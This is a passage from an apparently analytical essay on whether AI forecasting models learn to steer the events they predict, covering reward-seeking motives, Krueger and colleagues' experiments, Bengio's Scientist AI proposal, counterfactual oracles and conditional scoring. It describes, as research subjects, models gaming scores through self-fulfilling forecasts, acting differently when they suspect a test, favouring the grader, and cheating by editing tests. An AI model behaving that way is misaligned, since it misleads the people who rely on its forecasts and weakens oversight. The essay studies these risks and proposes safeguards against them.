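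Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of such motives. One model might want a high reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the credit its current action receives. These two would behave alike in forecasting training, because a single score at the end of the rollout determines the credit for every step. A third might want to stay in use, and would accept a worse score if that made its developers more likely to deploy it.

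Arun's proposal for recursive forecasting assumes a short-horizon model, one that cares about rewards arriving soon after it answers. Such a model has a motive to influence next week's sales but little motive to influence an election three years away. A short horizon also makes large schemes less attractive. Redwood Research argues that disempowering people takes many actions, so it is a plausible route to reward only if the model treats a long stretch of work as one episode or colludes across separate episodes. A self-fulfilling forecast takes only one answer, so a short horizon protects against it much less.

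It is unclear what a reward-seeker does once training has ended. Redwood Research suggests that it may act as if it were still in training, because a model that made less effort whenever it thought training was over would lose reward whenever it was wrong about that. This would be mildly reassuring for a forecaster trained only on past questions. If it treats every question as an old one whose outcome is already fixed, it can expect to score best by reporting its honest forecast.

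The reassurance weakens as the model becomes more confident that a question is live and that someone will score the answer. In the sales example, the best-scoring forecast is 67.4% if the model assigns a 90% probability to the question being archived, 72.2% if it assigns 50%, and 100% if it is certain the question is live. Time-masked environments make old questions look current, which should keep a model unsure whether a question is live. A developer could undo this by telling the model that its record on live questions will decide whether it stays in service.

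### Keeping whatever has the best live record

Selection between models can favour those that influence events, even if no model seeks reward. For example, a developer might have two versions of a forecaster. One reports the probabilities it estimates, while the other always answers 100% when an event is more likely than not, perhaps only because its training divided rewards by their spread.

A developer who compares the honest and overconfident versions on archived questions keeps the honest one. But a developer who runs each version in a different region and keeps the one with the better record tends to keep the overconfident one, because its forecasts pushed events towards certainty. The same happens if customers compare suppliers whose forecasts influenced different events. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that companies commonly test models and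 decide which to deploy, so this second round of selection follows almost any training method.

Comparing versions on the same events removes the advantage, as it did for rollouts that share an outcome. Contests such as FutureEval compare bots this way.

This kind of selection is also slow. In the sales example, with separate audiences, each version would need to make about 1,500 forecasts before the overconfident version's lead of 0.022 in Brier penalty reached twice its standard error. If each forecast had half as much influence, and the overconfident version gave its best-scoring answer of 72.2%, each version would need about 79,000. A company choosing between two suppliers based on forty quarterly forecasts would mostly be rewarding luck. The selection pressure becomes serious only when forecasts are numerous and influential, or when many rounds of selection add up.

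The best-known experiments on this problem predate today's forecasting models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learning systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

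In the simplest test, a predictor estimates two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes its expected error on the current step. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no variance on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. The predictor can therefore accept at least 0.25 of extra squared error now to make its next task easier. Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this.

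Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often came to make the false prediction. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common.

This happened even when replacement followed every step, so a learner had no time to benefit from its false prediction before the next replacement. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was picking up a correlation, which doesn't require any learner to plan. A learner that makes the false prediction now probably also made it on the previous step, so its current task is easy and it scores well.

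In a second test, each learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, was set to value only immediate reward and trained without a population of models, but it still failed in three of five runs. Removing selection between models therefore does not always prevent this failure.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed its users' interests. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed its users faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak predictors may not learn to influence users in this way.

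Their remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive benefits from any manipulation. This resembles scoring two forecasters on the same event. Rotation largely worked in the two small tests but failed in the recommender.

All of these systems were tiny, and Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into each environment. The experiments show that changing how developers select models can reveal an incentive that the loss function already contained. They do not measure how strong this effect would be in a language model.

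### Reasons to expect an honest forecaster

There is a good case that archive training mostly produces the first rule, reporting q. This takes fewer steps than predicting the audience's reaction to each possible answer and then comparing scores. *The behavioral selection model* describes a bias toward speed in reinforcement learning that would favour the shorter method. It adds that a model may lose machinery that training never uses, and a forecaster trained on an archive never practises influencing events.

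The same essay notes that many current models probably finish training without learning forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. A forecaster trained only on past questions is even less likely to learn to influence events, because training offered no reward for it.

With a strictly proper score and a clean archive, a forecaster also loses no reward on average by being honest, which is unusual in training. In coding, a model that does what its developers intend loses reward whenever a faulty test rewards a wrong answer, so training pushes it towards passing the test instead. Leaked answers, biased resolvers and rewards for agreeing with other models make the best-scoring forecast differ from the model's honest judgement of the evidence it was meant to use. The model then gets practice in working out what the grader will reward.

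Most individual forecasts barely affect the events they predict, so a model would gain almost nothing by exaggerating them. Even a model that consistently pursued reward would do little harm in such cases.

The argument from simplicity is the weakest of these, because simplicity also favours a general goal. The rule "get a good score" covers forecasting, coding and mathematics, so a model that had already learned it elsewhere might need to learn little more to apply it to forecasts. Although archive training gives the model no practice at influencing events, it also cannot penalise attempts that never occur.

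For these reasons, a model seems unlikely to steer events deliberately if it has modest abilities, starts without a general tendency to seek reward, and trains only on a clean archive of past questions. Deliberate steering seems more plausible in a capable model that starts with that tendency and has learned that many people will act on its answers.

### What the starting model brings

Every prominent forecaster started from a model that had already been trained. Thinking Machines describes Mantic's first model as a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, Chandak and colleagues began with Qwen3-8B, and the cached-internet forecaster began with DeepSeek V3.1. The developers of these models had already post-trained them in other ways, so a forecaster's good or bad behaviour may have nothing to do with accuracy training.

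Some of what a forecaster inherits from the model it is built on should make it less likely to try to influence events. OpenAI says it designed the gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies by default. A forecaster built on one might refuse to start a bank run because of OpenAI's earlier work, and its developer might wrongly credit the scoring rule.

A model can also inherit less welcome tendencies, such as favoring its grader's preferences over those of other authorities. Højmark and colleagues tested the unmodified gpt-oss-120b with pairs of copies. One copy believed that its grader preferred one of two harmless coding styles and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the other. The second copy believed the reverse. The model used a style 33 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader, rather than the other authority, preferred it. The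 gap was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests.

The 33-point figure is less reliable than the increase, because one set of invented documents may have been more persuasive than another. The figure also comes from short programming tasks, but it suggests that Mantic's forecaster already had some tendency to follow a grader before it received any forecasting rewards.

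Training on past questions might weaken an inherited habit of influencing people. Hudson tested something similar in a toy world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated decision-maker chose an action after reading a network's forecast for each one. Hudson first trained the networks with gradients that included the forecasts' effect on the choice, and they learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable outcomes. Removing that part of the gradient, which Hudson likens to training only on historical data, reduced the steering. A method that set two different predictions from the same network against each other reduced it faster and further.

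This is less reassuring than it seems, because the networks exerted influence by making false forecasts about particular actions, which further training could correct directly. A language model that exaggerates only when it expects readers would not make these errors on past questions, so training would have nothing to correct. Hudson also found that training the networks on historical data first made no major difference to the results, so earlier training in honest prediction gave little protection once training began to reward influence.

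### A test that would tell the two models apart

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests whether language models trained on forecasting try to influence the events they forecast. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run, because the events could be simulated.

The researchers would test a model before archive training and several snapshots from during and after it. As a control, they would also test a copy given a similar amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics, to separate the effect of forecasting from that of more training in general. Each model would forecast whether the sales of invented companies will rise, under two conditions. In the sealed condition, nobody reads the forecast until the sales figures are out, and the evidence supports a probability of 2/3. In the published condition, distributors see the forecast, and a forecast probability of p makes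 the chance of a rise 0.4 + 0.4p. The honest answer is 2/3 in both conditions, so ordinary errors of judgement should largely cancel when the researchers compare the two.

For a second set of companies, the chance that sales rise would be 0.2 + 0.4p after a forecast of p is published, so the honest answer would be 1/3. This set distinguishes a model that chooses answers to score well from one that chooses answers to raise sales. The table shows what idealised models would answer.

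| Model | Sealed, honest answer 67% | Published, honest answer 67% | Sealed, honest answer 33% | Published, honest answer 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its beliefs | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Overconfident | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Wants sales to rise | 67% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Seeks the best score | 67% | 100% | 33% | 0% |

The researchers would measure how far publication moves the forecast from the fixed point towards the nearer certainty, which is 100% for the first set and 0% for the second. Averaged over both sets, this shift is 33 points for the score-seeker, zero for the honest and overconfident models, and −17 for the model whose goal is higher sales. If individual forecasts varied by about 10 points, 400 forecasts in each condition would be enough to detect an average shift of two points. The researchers would also have to ask each model separately to calculate the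 fixed point, since a model that gets the algebra wrong might appear to be manipulating its readers.

Archive training would not have caused a shift that was already present in the starting model. But if the shift grew during archive training, and grew more than it did in the mathematics control, that would be evidence against the claim that accuracy training leaves a model indifferent to outcomes.

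To test whether the model was pursuing its score, the researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train one copy on documents stating that the grader uses the outcome after the forecast is published, and another on documents stating that the grader uses a simulated outcome in which nobody saw the forecast. If the model was pursuing its score, only the first copy would exaggerate. Documents are better than a prompt for giving the model this information, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such prompts as tests and answer to please the evaluator.

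A null result would be harder to interpret. The model might be honest, might have failed to connect the documents with the task, or might have the goal of staying deployed and behave well because the situation looks like a test. The researchers could at least check that their measure works by including a model deliberately trained to exaggerate published forecasts. To test selection directly, they could then run twenty versions in separate simulated markets, repeatedly replace the worst scorers with copies of the best, and see whether the survivors' published forecasts drift away from the fixed point.

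## The Scientist AI standard: training that ignores consequences

One way to avoid inherited motives is to train a predictor from random parameters. Bengio and colleagues propose doing this for what they call the Scientist AI Predictor, using data that separates facts from claims and a training procedure that never uses the effects of the predictor's answers. Nobody has built it yet, and their paper gives requirements and a safety argument instead of a finished design. The requirements still provide a strict standard for judging existing forecasting models.

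### Separating facts from what people say

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true. Training should bring this answer as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

The prior P_0 spreads probability over possible causal explanations of the world and gives more to those with shorter descriptions. Conditioning on D_n, a fixed dataset of n observations, moves probability towards the explanations that fit the data.

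Every observation in the dataset has to be true, but much of what people write is false. Bengio and colleagues therefore rewrite the data before training, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are recorded as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, which states who made a claim and when. Their example is a 2025 statement by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor is given as fact only that the society made this statement.

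To explain a recorded claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. Suppose a company's sales have a 50% chance of rising next quarter, and the company then announces that they will rise. If companies make such announcements before 90% of the quarters in which sales rise and 80% of those in which they fall, the announcement raises the chance only to 53%. Users can ask about the sales themselves, rather than what a company would say about them, by putting the question in the form reserved for facts.

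Contextualization is also meant to keep human motives out of the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that language models pick up a drive for self-preservation by imitating people. A model trained to explain why a person pleads to stay alive, rather than to imitate the plea, should be less likely to pick up that drive.

There are few verified facts about politics or business, so the Predictor's training data would rarely use the factual form on those subjects. Bengio and colleagues assume the Predictor would generalise from other subjects, and suggest checks, such as testing whether a statement and its translation get the same probability. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio (2025) answered in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the meanings of these unobserved statements might drift.

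### What training may not use

Consequence-invariant training never lets the effects of deploying a prediction influence which predictor is selected. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model. The rule covers expected effects as well as observed ones. Bengio explains that a system trained to minimise the errors it expects to make after deployment could gain by biasing its answers so that engineers give it more computing power, even if it had no contact with the outside world during training.

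The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers when developers ask what would happen if the system published a given number. In the sales example, where publishing a forecast of p gives sales a 0.4 + 0.4p chance of rising, the correct answer is 40% if the system publishes 0%, and 80% if it publishes 100%. Each question has only one correct answer. A separate program then decides what to publish.

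This is a practical version of the predictor Dai wanted, which would act as if it had no influence on the answer. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. Existing data don't show how people react to a predictor that nobody has deployed. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

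The formal definition uses relabellings. A relabelling σ swaps possible worlds without altering the past or changing any event's prior probability. Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow which of two otherwise identical suppliers wins a contract. One relabelling swaps the worlds in which the coin lands heads with those in which it lands tails. Let σy be the statement y after the swap, and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question the way Q answers the swapped question. The definition then has three parts:

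- A predictor is invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every relabelling.
- An objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is invariant if ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}), where ν is the probability that one step of training turns the earlier predictor into the later one.

An invariant predictor gives both suppliers a 50% chance. An invariant objective can't include a bonus for making the first supplier win, because swapping the suppliers would give the bonus to the second. An invariant predictor can still give forecasts other than 50%. If sales have a 70% chance of rising, no relabelling can swap a rise with a fall, because the two have different probabilities.

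Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is invariant. A predictor that gives the same probability to everything is also invariant, so invariance does not guarantee accuracy. A randomly initialised network will almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors will favour some futures over others. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the objective and the training process.

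### A random walk that forecasts can steer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes the probability of a step to the right. The step then goes right with that probability, except that values below 25% count as 25% and values above 75% count as 75%. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the number without losing accuracy.

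Now swap left and right everywhere, including in the random draws and the published forecasts. This mirror relabelling does not change any prior probability, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the current position. If the predictor says 75% at +2, it must say 25% at −2, and at zero it must say 50%. It therefore can't guide the walk to +5 from both sides. To do that, it would have to say 75% at both +2 and −2.

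Bengio and colleagues admit that the mirror relabelling does not protect against steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They do not score the forecasts, but it is easy to calculate the long-run average Brier penalty for several ways of publishing them.

| Published chance of a step right | What the walk does | Average Brier penalty | Allowed by the mirror relabelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
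| 50% everywhere | Wanders | 0.250 | Yes |
| 75% everywhere | Drifts right | 0.188 | No |
| 75% below +5, 50% at +5, 25% above it | Stays near +5 | 0.208 | No |
| 75% below 0, 50% at 0, 25% above it | Stays near 0 | 0.208 | Yes |
| 25% below 0, 50% at 0, 75% above it | Runs off to one side | 0.188 | Yes |

Steering towards zero keeps the walk within one step of zero about 78% of the time, whereas a walk with 50% forecasts is typically around 100 steps away after 10,000 steps.

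The last row matters more for forecasting. A predictor can push the walk away from zero, in whichever direction chance first takes it, making almost every step easier to predict. A reward for live accuracy would favour this over publishing 50% everywhere. That reward would be the same whether the walk ran off to the left or to the right, so swapping the two does not change it. The mirror relabelling therefore misses an incentive to make the world predictable. The informal rule does exclude such a reward, because the reward depends on what happens after publication. Other relabellings might exclude it too, but Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the informal and formal rules to future work.

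The example also depends on its prior, which treats every possible set of published forecasts as equally likely before deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior were instead certain of one self-consistent set of forecasts, a predictor that published that set would count as invariant. By that reasoning, even a predictor that steers to +5 could count as invariant.

Protection increases with the number of equally likely alternatives. In a second version of the example, the positions form a ring and a random draw sets the starting point. No position is special, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them. It is unknown how many such symmetries the real world has, or how many of them a predictor's questions could express.

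### How the safety bound works

The safety argument concerns a harmful event that the developers specify, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor itself expects to raise the risk of this event too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, publishing its answers raises the odds of the event by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing. Their theorem is

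probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 100%, so it gives no protection.

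The bands are needed because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks, and training has to find them. The theorem is therefore about whether training favours dangerous predictors over others that are about equally close to the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of winning.

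The chatbot calculation rests on a weak assumption, that a predictor's errors on different replies are independent. A predictor that generally treats friendly conversation as trustworthy could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in 10,000 had this tendency, R would be at least 10^−4. Bengio and colleagues say that the percentage is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training barely penalises the harmful errors.

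The Go example shows why C matters as much as R. Winning strategies are extremely rare, but reinforcement learning finds them because it rewards winning. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training has no comparable signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could select them only by accident.

The short proof averages over the bands and uses the definitions of C and R. Bengio and colleagues proved that the bound holds if a suitable C exists, but they only argued that C and R are small. Neither number can be calculated in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm the claim.

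They also give a simpler result that does not need C or R. If training brings the Predictor all the way to the posterior, the system is as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This assumes the guardrail works well enough when its risk estimates come from the posterior, which may be wrong if the data are poor. Neither result covers misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors.

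### Which forecasting methods meet the standard

Bengio and colleagues do not discuss reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, so some of the verdicts below are inferences from their rules.

| Practice | Meets the informal rule? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Archive training on settled outcomes | Apparently | Inference |
| Learning to search a stored archive of old documents | Apparently | Inference |
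| Live training on forecasts kept secret until the outcome | Arguably | Inference |
| Live training on published forecasts | No | Stated in the paper |
| Choosing between versions by their errors after deployment | No | Stated in the paper |
| Adding later observations to the data for a new training run | Yes | Stated in the paper |

Archive training appears to meet the informal rule because the reward compares a forecast with an outcome that the forecast can't affect. Bengio came close to endorsing the idea in the 80,000 Hours interview, when he agreed that developers could make an existing model more honest by having it predict past events from earlier data alone. But he was thinking of training with the Scientist AI objective, and had just explained why he rejects reinforcement learning aimed at achieving something in the world.

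A reward based only on past questions is invariant, as the formal rule requires, because relabelling the future doesn't change those questions. The training updates may not be invariant, though. When training changes a network's answer about last year's sales, it also changes its answers about next year's, and nothing guarantees that those changes treat two equally likely futures alike. A neural network trained with the Scientist AI objective would have the same problem unless its designers found a way to build in the symmetry.

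The data used in archive training also falls short of the Scientist AI standard. Forecasting models read news articles as ordinary text. A Scientist AI dataset would record that a newspaper reported a rise in sales and leave open whether the rise took place. Archive training treats the recorded outcome as fact, even when a language model extracted it from such a report.

The starting model, including any motives it already has, is a bigger obstacle. The safety bound requires that training never produce a kind of predictor that had no chance of appearing at random initialisation. A run that starts from one finished model breaks this condition at its first update. Bengio accepts that fine-tuning an existing model gives up the guarantees, but he thinks it may still work and wants to test whether it makes models more honest.

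Training a model to search can fit the standard if the search only gathers evidence. Bengio and colleagues allow tools that reduce the error on the current question, as long as new documents go through contextualization and training does not teach the Predictor to use tool calls to steer the world. A tool that searches a stored archive seems to qualify, but one that places trades does not.

FutureWorld's live training is harder to classify. Its developers kept the forecasts secret until the outcomes were known, which seems to satisfy the standard's purpose of preventing forecasts from influencing outcomes. But the training seems to break the stricter version of the standard, because Bengio rules out online reinforcement learning on real-world prediction errors and the Scientist AI design requires a dataset fixed in advance.

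Training on published forecasts always breaks the rule, even when several rollouts share one outcome and subtracting their average reward cancels the incentive to exaggerate. The standard is stricter than necessary in that case, but a developer who follows it doesn't have to rely on a cancellation that a change of algorithm could undo.

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between finished models using only measures calculated from the fixed data. Read literally, this rule would stop a company from picking a forecaster by its results in a live contest if people could act on the forecasts during the contest.

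A developer may still learn from what happened after deployment. Suppose the company publishes a forecast of 80% and sales rise. A new training run can include both the forecast and the sales figure as past events.

Retraining can still preserve an earlier model's influence. In the bank example, if the old model published a 90% chance of a run for many similar banks, about 90% of them suffered runs. A new model that sees those outcomes without the old forecasts will learn that such banks are very likely to fail, and publishing that prediction will keep it true. The Scientist AI design should handle this better because it treats a published forecast as a cause of what follows, whereas an ordinary archive of questions and answers may omit the forecast.

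### Is accuracy itself a goal?

One objection is that training a system to be accurate makes accuracy its goal, which gives it the usual reasons to seek power. Bengio himself told 80,000 Hours that an oracle whose goal was to make good predictions forever could lie today to get more computing power, or kill everyone to make the world easier to predict.

He answers that this goal comes from rewarding future predictions. Scientist AI training rewards only good explanations of existing data, which is also how scientists judge a theory. Bengio and colleagues add that the prior and the data fully determine the posterior's answers, so it has no reporting policy of its own. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out.

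This addresses the training signal but not everything a network might learn from it. In the discussion of the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objected that the post's examples assume an advanced agent locked in a box and told to predict, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

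Bengio and colleagues respond to a similar worry about goal-seeking processes inside the network. They argue that to cause serious harm, such a process would have to make the Predictor underestimate risks on many questions, and each underestimate would raise the Predictor's loss by moving it away from the posterior. They also require the Predictor to support its answers with explicit statements that people can inspect, though they concede that a network could hold beliefs it never states.

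Their response is stronger than anything archive training can currently offer, because their objective would penalise errors on questions about future harm as well as about the past. It is weaker against influence that involves no error. In the random walk, a predictor can steer the outcome while every forecast comes true, so the penalty for inaccuracy doesn't address the problem, and the response relies instead on the program that chooses what to publish.

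### Could such a predictor compete?

The published criticism is mostly about whether the plan is practical. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, critics say that the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

Bengio expects a full Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as a leading language model, since it would use the same kinds of network, the same raw text and similar optimisation methods. But the guarantees require training from scratch, and LawZero had raised only about $35 million from philanthropy at the time. It was negotiating with governments for much more. It planned to start with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters and hoped that good results would persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one. Using the Predictor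 to check another company's agent would roughly double the computing cost, because someone would have to train two models of similar ability.

Bengio also thinks that explicit, structured reasoning could make a Scientist AI more capable than current models. Wiblin was sceptical and argued that if this were true, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

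A predictor that runs no experiments may also learn less. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the existing data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. Bengio answers that a separate system could use the Predictor to work out which experiment would be most informative and whether it would be safe.

Some critics think that an AI's ability to act matters more than its knowledge. In a war, an AI system that tells soldiers where to aim would probably lose to one that aims and fires by itself, and a firm that consults an excellent AI adviser could lose to one staffed entirely by AI agents. On this view, a safe predictor would be most useful if governments first restricted the more dangerous systems. Without such limits, only some developers would ask it whether their plans were likely to end in disaster.

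Bengio's longer-term plan is to build agents on top of the Predictor and give them the same kind of guarantee. That could answer the commercial objection, but Bengio and colleagues' paper doesn't cover the safety of such agents. Archive training is a much more developed way to get forecasts, but it has none of the guarantees.

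## Scoring methods and safeguards that remove the incentive

Developers can weaken the incentive to influence events without building a new kind of predictor. They can change which forecasts they reward, which questions they ask or how they calculate scores. They can also check a forecast before releasing it. Each of these measures still leaves the predictor some way to influence events.

### Rewarding only the forecasts nobody reads

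Suppose the company wants to train its model on next quarter's sales and also send forecasts to its distributors. After each forecast, the company draws a random number. In 99% of cases, it publishes the forecast and never rewards the model for it. In the other 1%, it seals the forecast, waits for the sales figures and has a program calculate the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. If the company seals each forecast with probability ε, the expected reward for reporting p is

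ε × E[S(p, y) | forecast sealed]

This expression does not include the effect of publishing p, so under a proper scoring rule the best report is the probability of the event when nobody has read the forecast. The draw has to come after the model answers, because if the model were told beforehand that its forecast would be published, every answer would earn zero and it would have no incentive to be accurate.

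The method needs a lot of questions. If the company seals 1% of its forecasts, it has to make a million forecasts to get 10,000 training examples. At FutureWorld's rate of 500 new questions a day, that would take about five and a half years. Sealing a larger share speeds up training but leaves more customers without an answer.

The published forecasts also predict what would happen if nobody saw them, which is slightly different from what customers want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from sealed forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network correctly predicted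 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate.

This mismatch is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want forecasts that help them prevent those dangers. In the simplified Covid example, where a forecast above 50% makes the government act, a counterfactual oracle would report a 100% chance of many cases. The government would then act and keep cases low, so the forecast would turn out wrong.

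The design needs an outcome to score even when the forecast is sealed. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody still has to try the treatment. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting a sealed question to a second oracle, because the first would then score best by predicting what happens after people read the second's answer. This rule may be hard to keep, because, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes, building one oracle suggests that others can be built. Random sealing also doesn't address cases where a company chooses between models by their published records, or where a model's goal is something other than a high score.

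*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids withholding real forecasts. The system chooses its answer by planning in an internal model of the world, which the designers edit so that nobody in the model reads the answer. This requires a planning model that designers can inspect and edit, which language models trained to forecast don't have.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system to a short list of safe answers so it can't write anything persuasive. A forecaster that may report only probabilities from 0.001 to 0.999, in steps of 0.001, has 999 possible answers, or just under 10 bits. That rules out blackmail and clever arguments, as long as customers never see the model's reasoning. But a single number can still start a bank run, so the design doesn't remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts.

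### Asking what would happen under each response

A published forecast affects an event mainly through what people do after reading it, so the company can ask for conditional forecasts, one for each possible response. Boeken and colleagues show that this works in the Covid example, where no single forecast can be correct. The chance of many cases is 100% if the government does nothing and 0% if it acts, and both statements stay true whatever the government decides. This method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the responses named in the question.

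*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a public prediction platform, recommends conditional wording partly for its effect on morale. A trusted but gloomy forecast could convince people that effort is pointless, and adding "if no action is taken" reminds them that action could change the outcome. The platform would also show several scenarios side by side.

When someone uses conditional forecasts to make a choice, the forecaster gains a new way to influence what happens. Suppose a company can launch product A, which has a 60% chance of success, or product B, which has a 10% chance. It launches the product with the better forecast and can then score only that forecast.

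| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Product launched | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 10% (honest) | A | 0.24 |
| 5% (false) | 10% (honest) | B | 0.09 |

The forecaster scores better by persuading the company to reject its best product, A, in favor of B, whose failure is easy to predict. A calibration check would not detect this, because the forecaster was honest about B and nobody tests its forecast for A.

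Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring formula cannot solve this for a single forecaster. As Hudson explains it, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast will get the one that is actually best. A rule that favoured good outcomes could do better, but the developer would have to specify which outcomes are good, and the forecaster would have a stake in them.

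Hudson's hospital example shows how serious the error can be. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with intensive care, which the hospital gives to anyone whose predicted risk is above 70%. With a single forecast per patient, the best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which keeps the patient out of intensive care. Asking for two conditional forecasts, one for each kind of care, doesn't help. The forecaster does best by honestly reporting 90% for ordinary care and falsely reporting an even higher risk for intensive care, because the expected Brier penalty for an accurate forecast is 0.09 under ordinary care and 0.16 under intensive care.

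Archive training avoids this incentive because someone has already made the choice. But past choices were not random, so a model that learns from them may confuse the effect of an action with the effect of the circumstances that led to it. For example, companies often cut prices when demand is weak, so a forecaster could correctly learn that sales tend to be low when prices are cut, even if every cut raised sales. Alexander describes the same problem for elections and the economy, and reports that forecasting experts suggested AI systems could make separate forecasts for many combinations of background conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute is measuring how well AI systems distinguish causation from correlation using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

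With a single forecaster, one remedy is to make the decision partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) developed this approach in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*. Suppose the company launches the product with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, then divides the forecaster's penalty by the chance the launched product had of being chosen. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is then 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever product the company prefers. Rating A at 5% raises the total to 0.63, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying.

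Under this method, the company must sometimes launch the product it expects to fail. That may be acceptable for a breakfast cereal, but a hospital can't withhold intensive care at random to give its software an incentive to report accurately. Rarely chosen options also make training noisy, because the penalty for an option chosen 5% of the time is multiplied by 20. Hudson discusses another remedy, from Oesterheld and Conitzer, which lets the expert choose the action and rewards it according to how much the decision-maker values the result. This identifies the best action, but it no longer trains a predictor, because it rewards the system for outcomes.

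### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution is to score two or more forecasters on the same decision and reward each one for beating the others. For n forecasters, the score of forecaster i after the decision-maker takes action a is

S_i = s(p_i,a) − (average of s(p_j,a) over the other n − 1 forecasters)

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule and p_i,a is forecaster i's prediction for that action. The scores always add up to zero. With two forecasters, the Brier rule and an action whose true chance of success is q, the first forecaster's expected score is

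(p_2 − q)² − (p_1 − q)²

The unpredictability term, q(1 − q), cancels, so steering the company towards a predictable product helps both forecasters equally and doesn't make either more likely to win.

Hudson pairs this score with an optimistic decision rule. The decision-maker judges each option only by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. The next table applies both rules to the two products. Both forecasters honestly give B a 10% chance.

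| First forecast for A | Second forecast for A | Product launched | First score | Second score |
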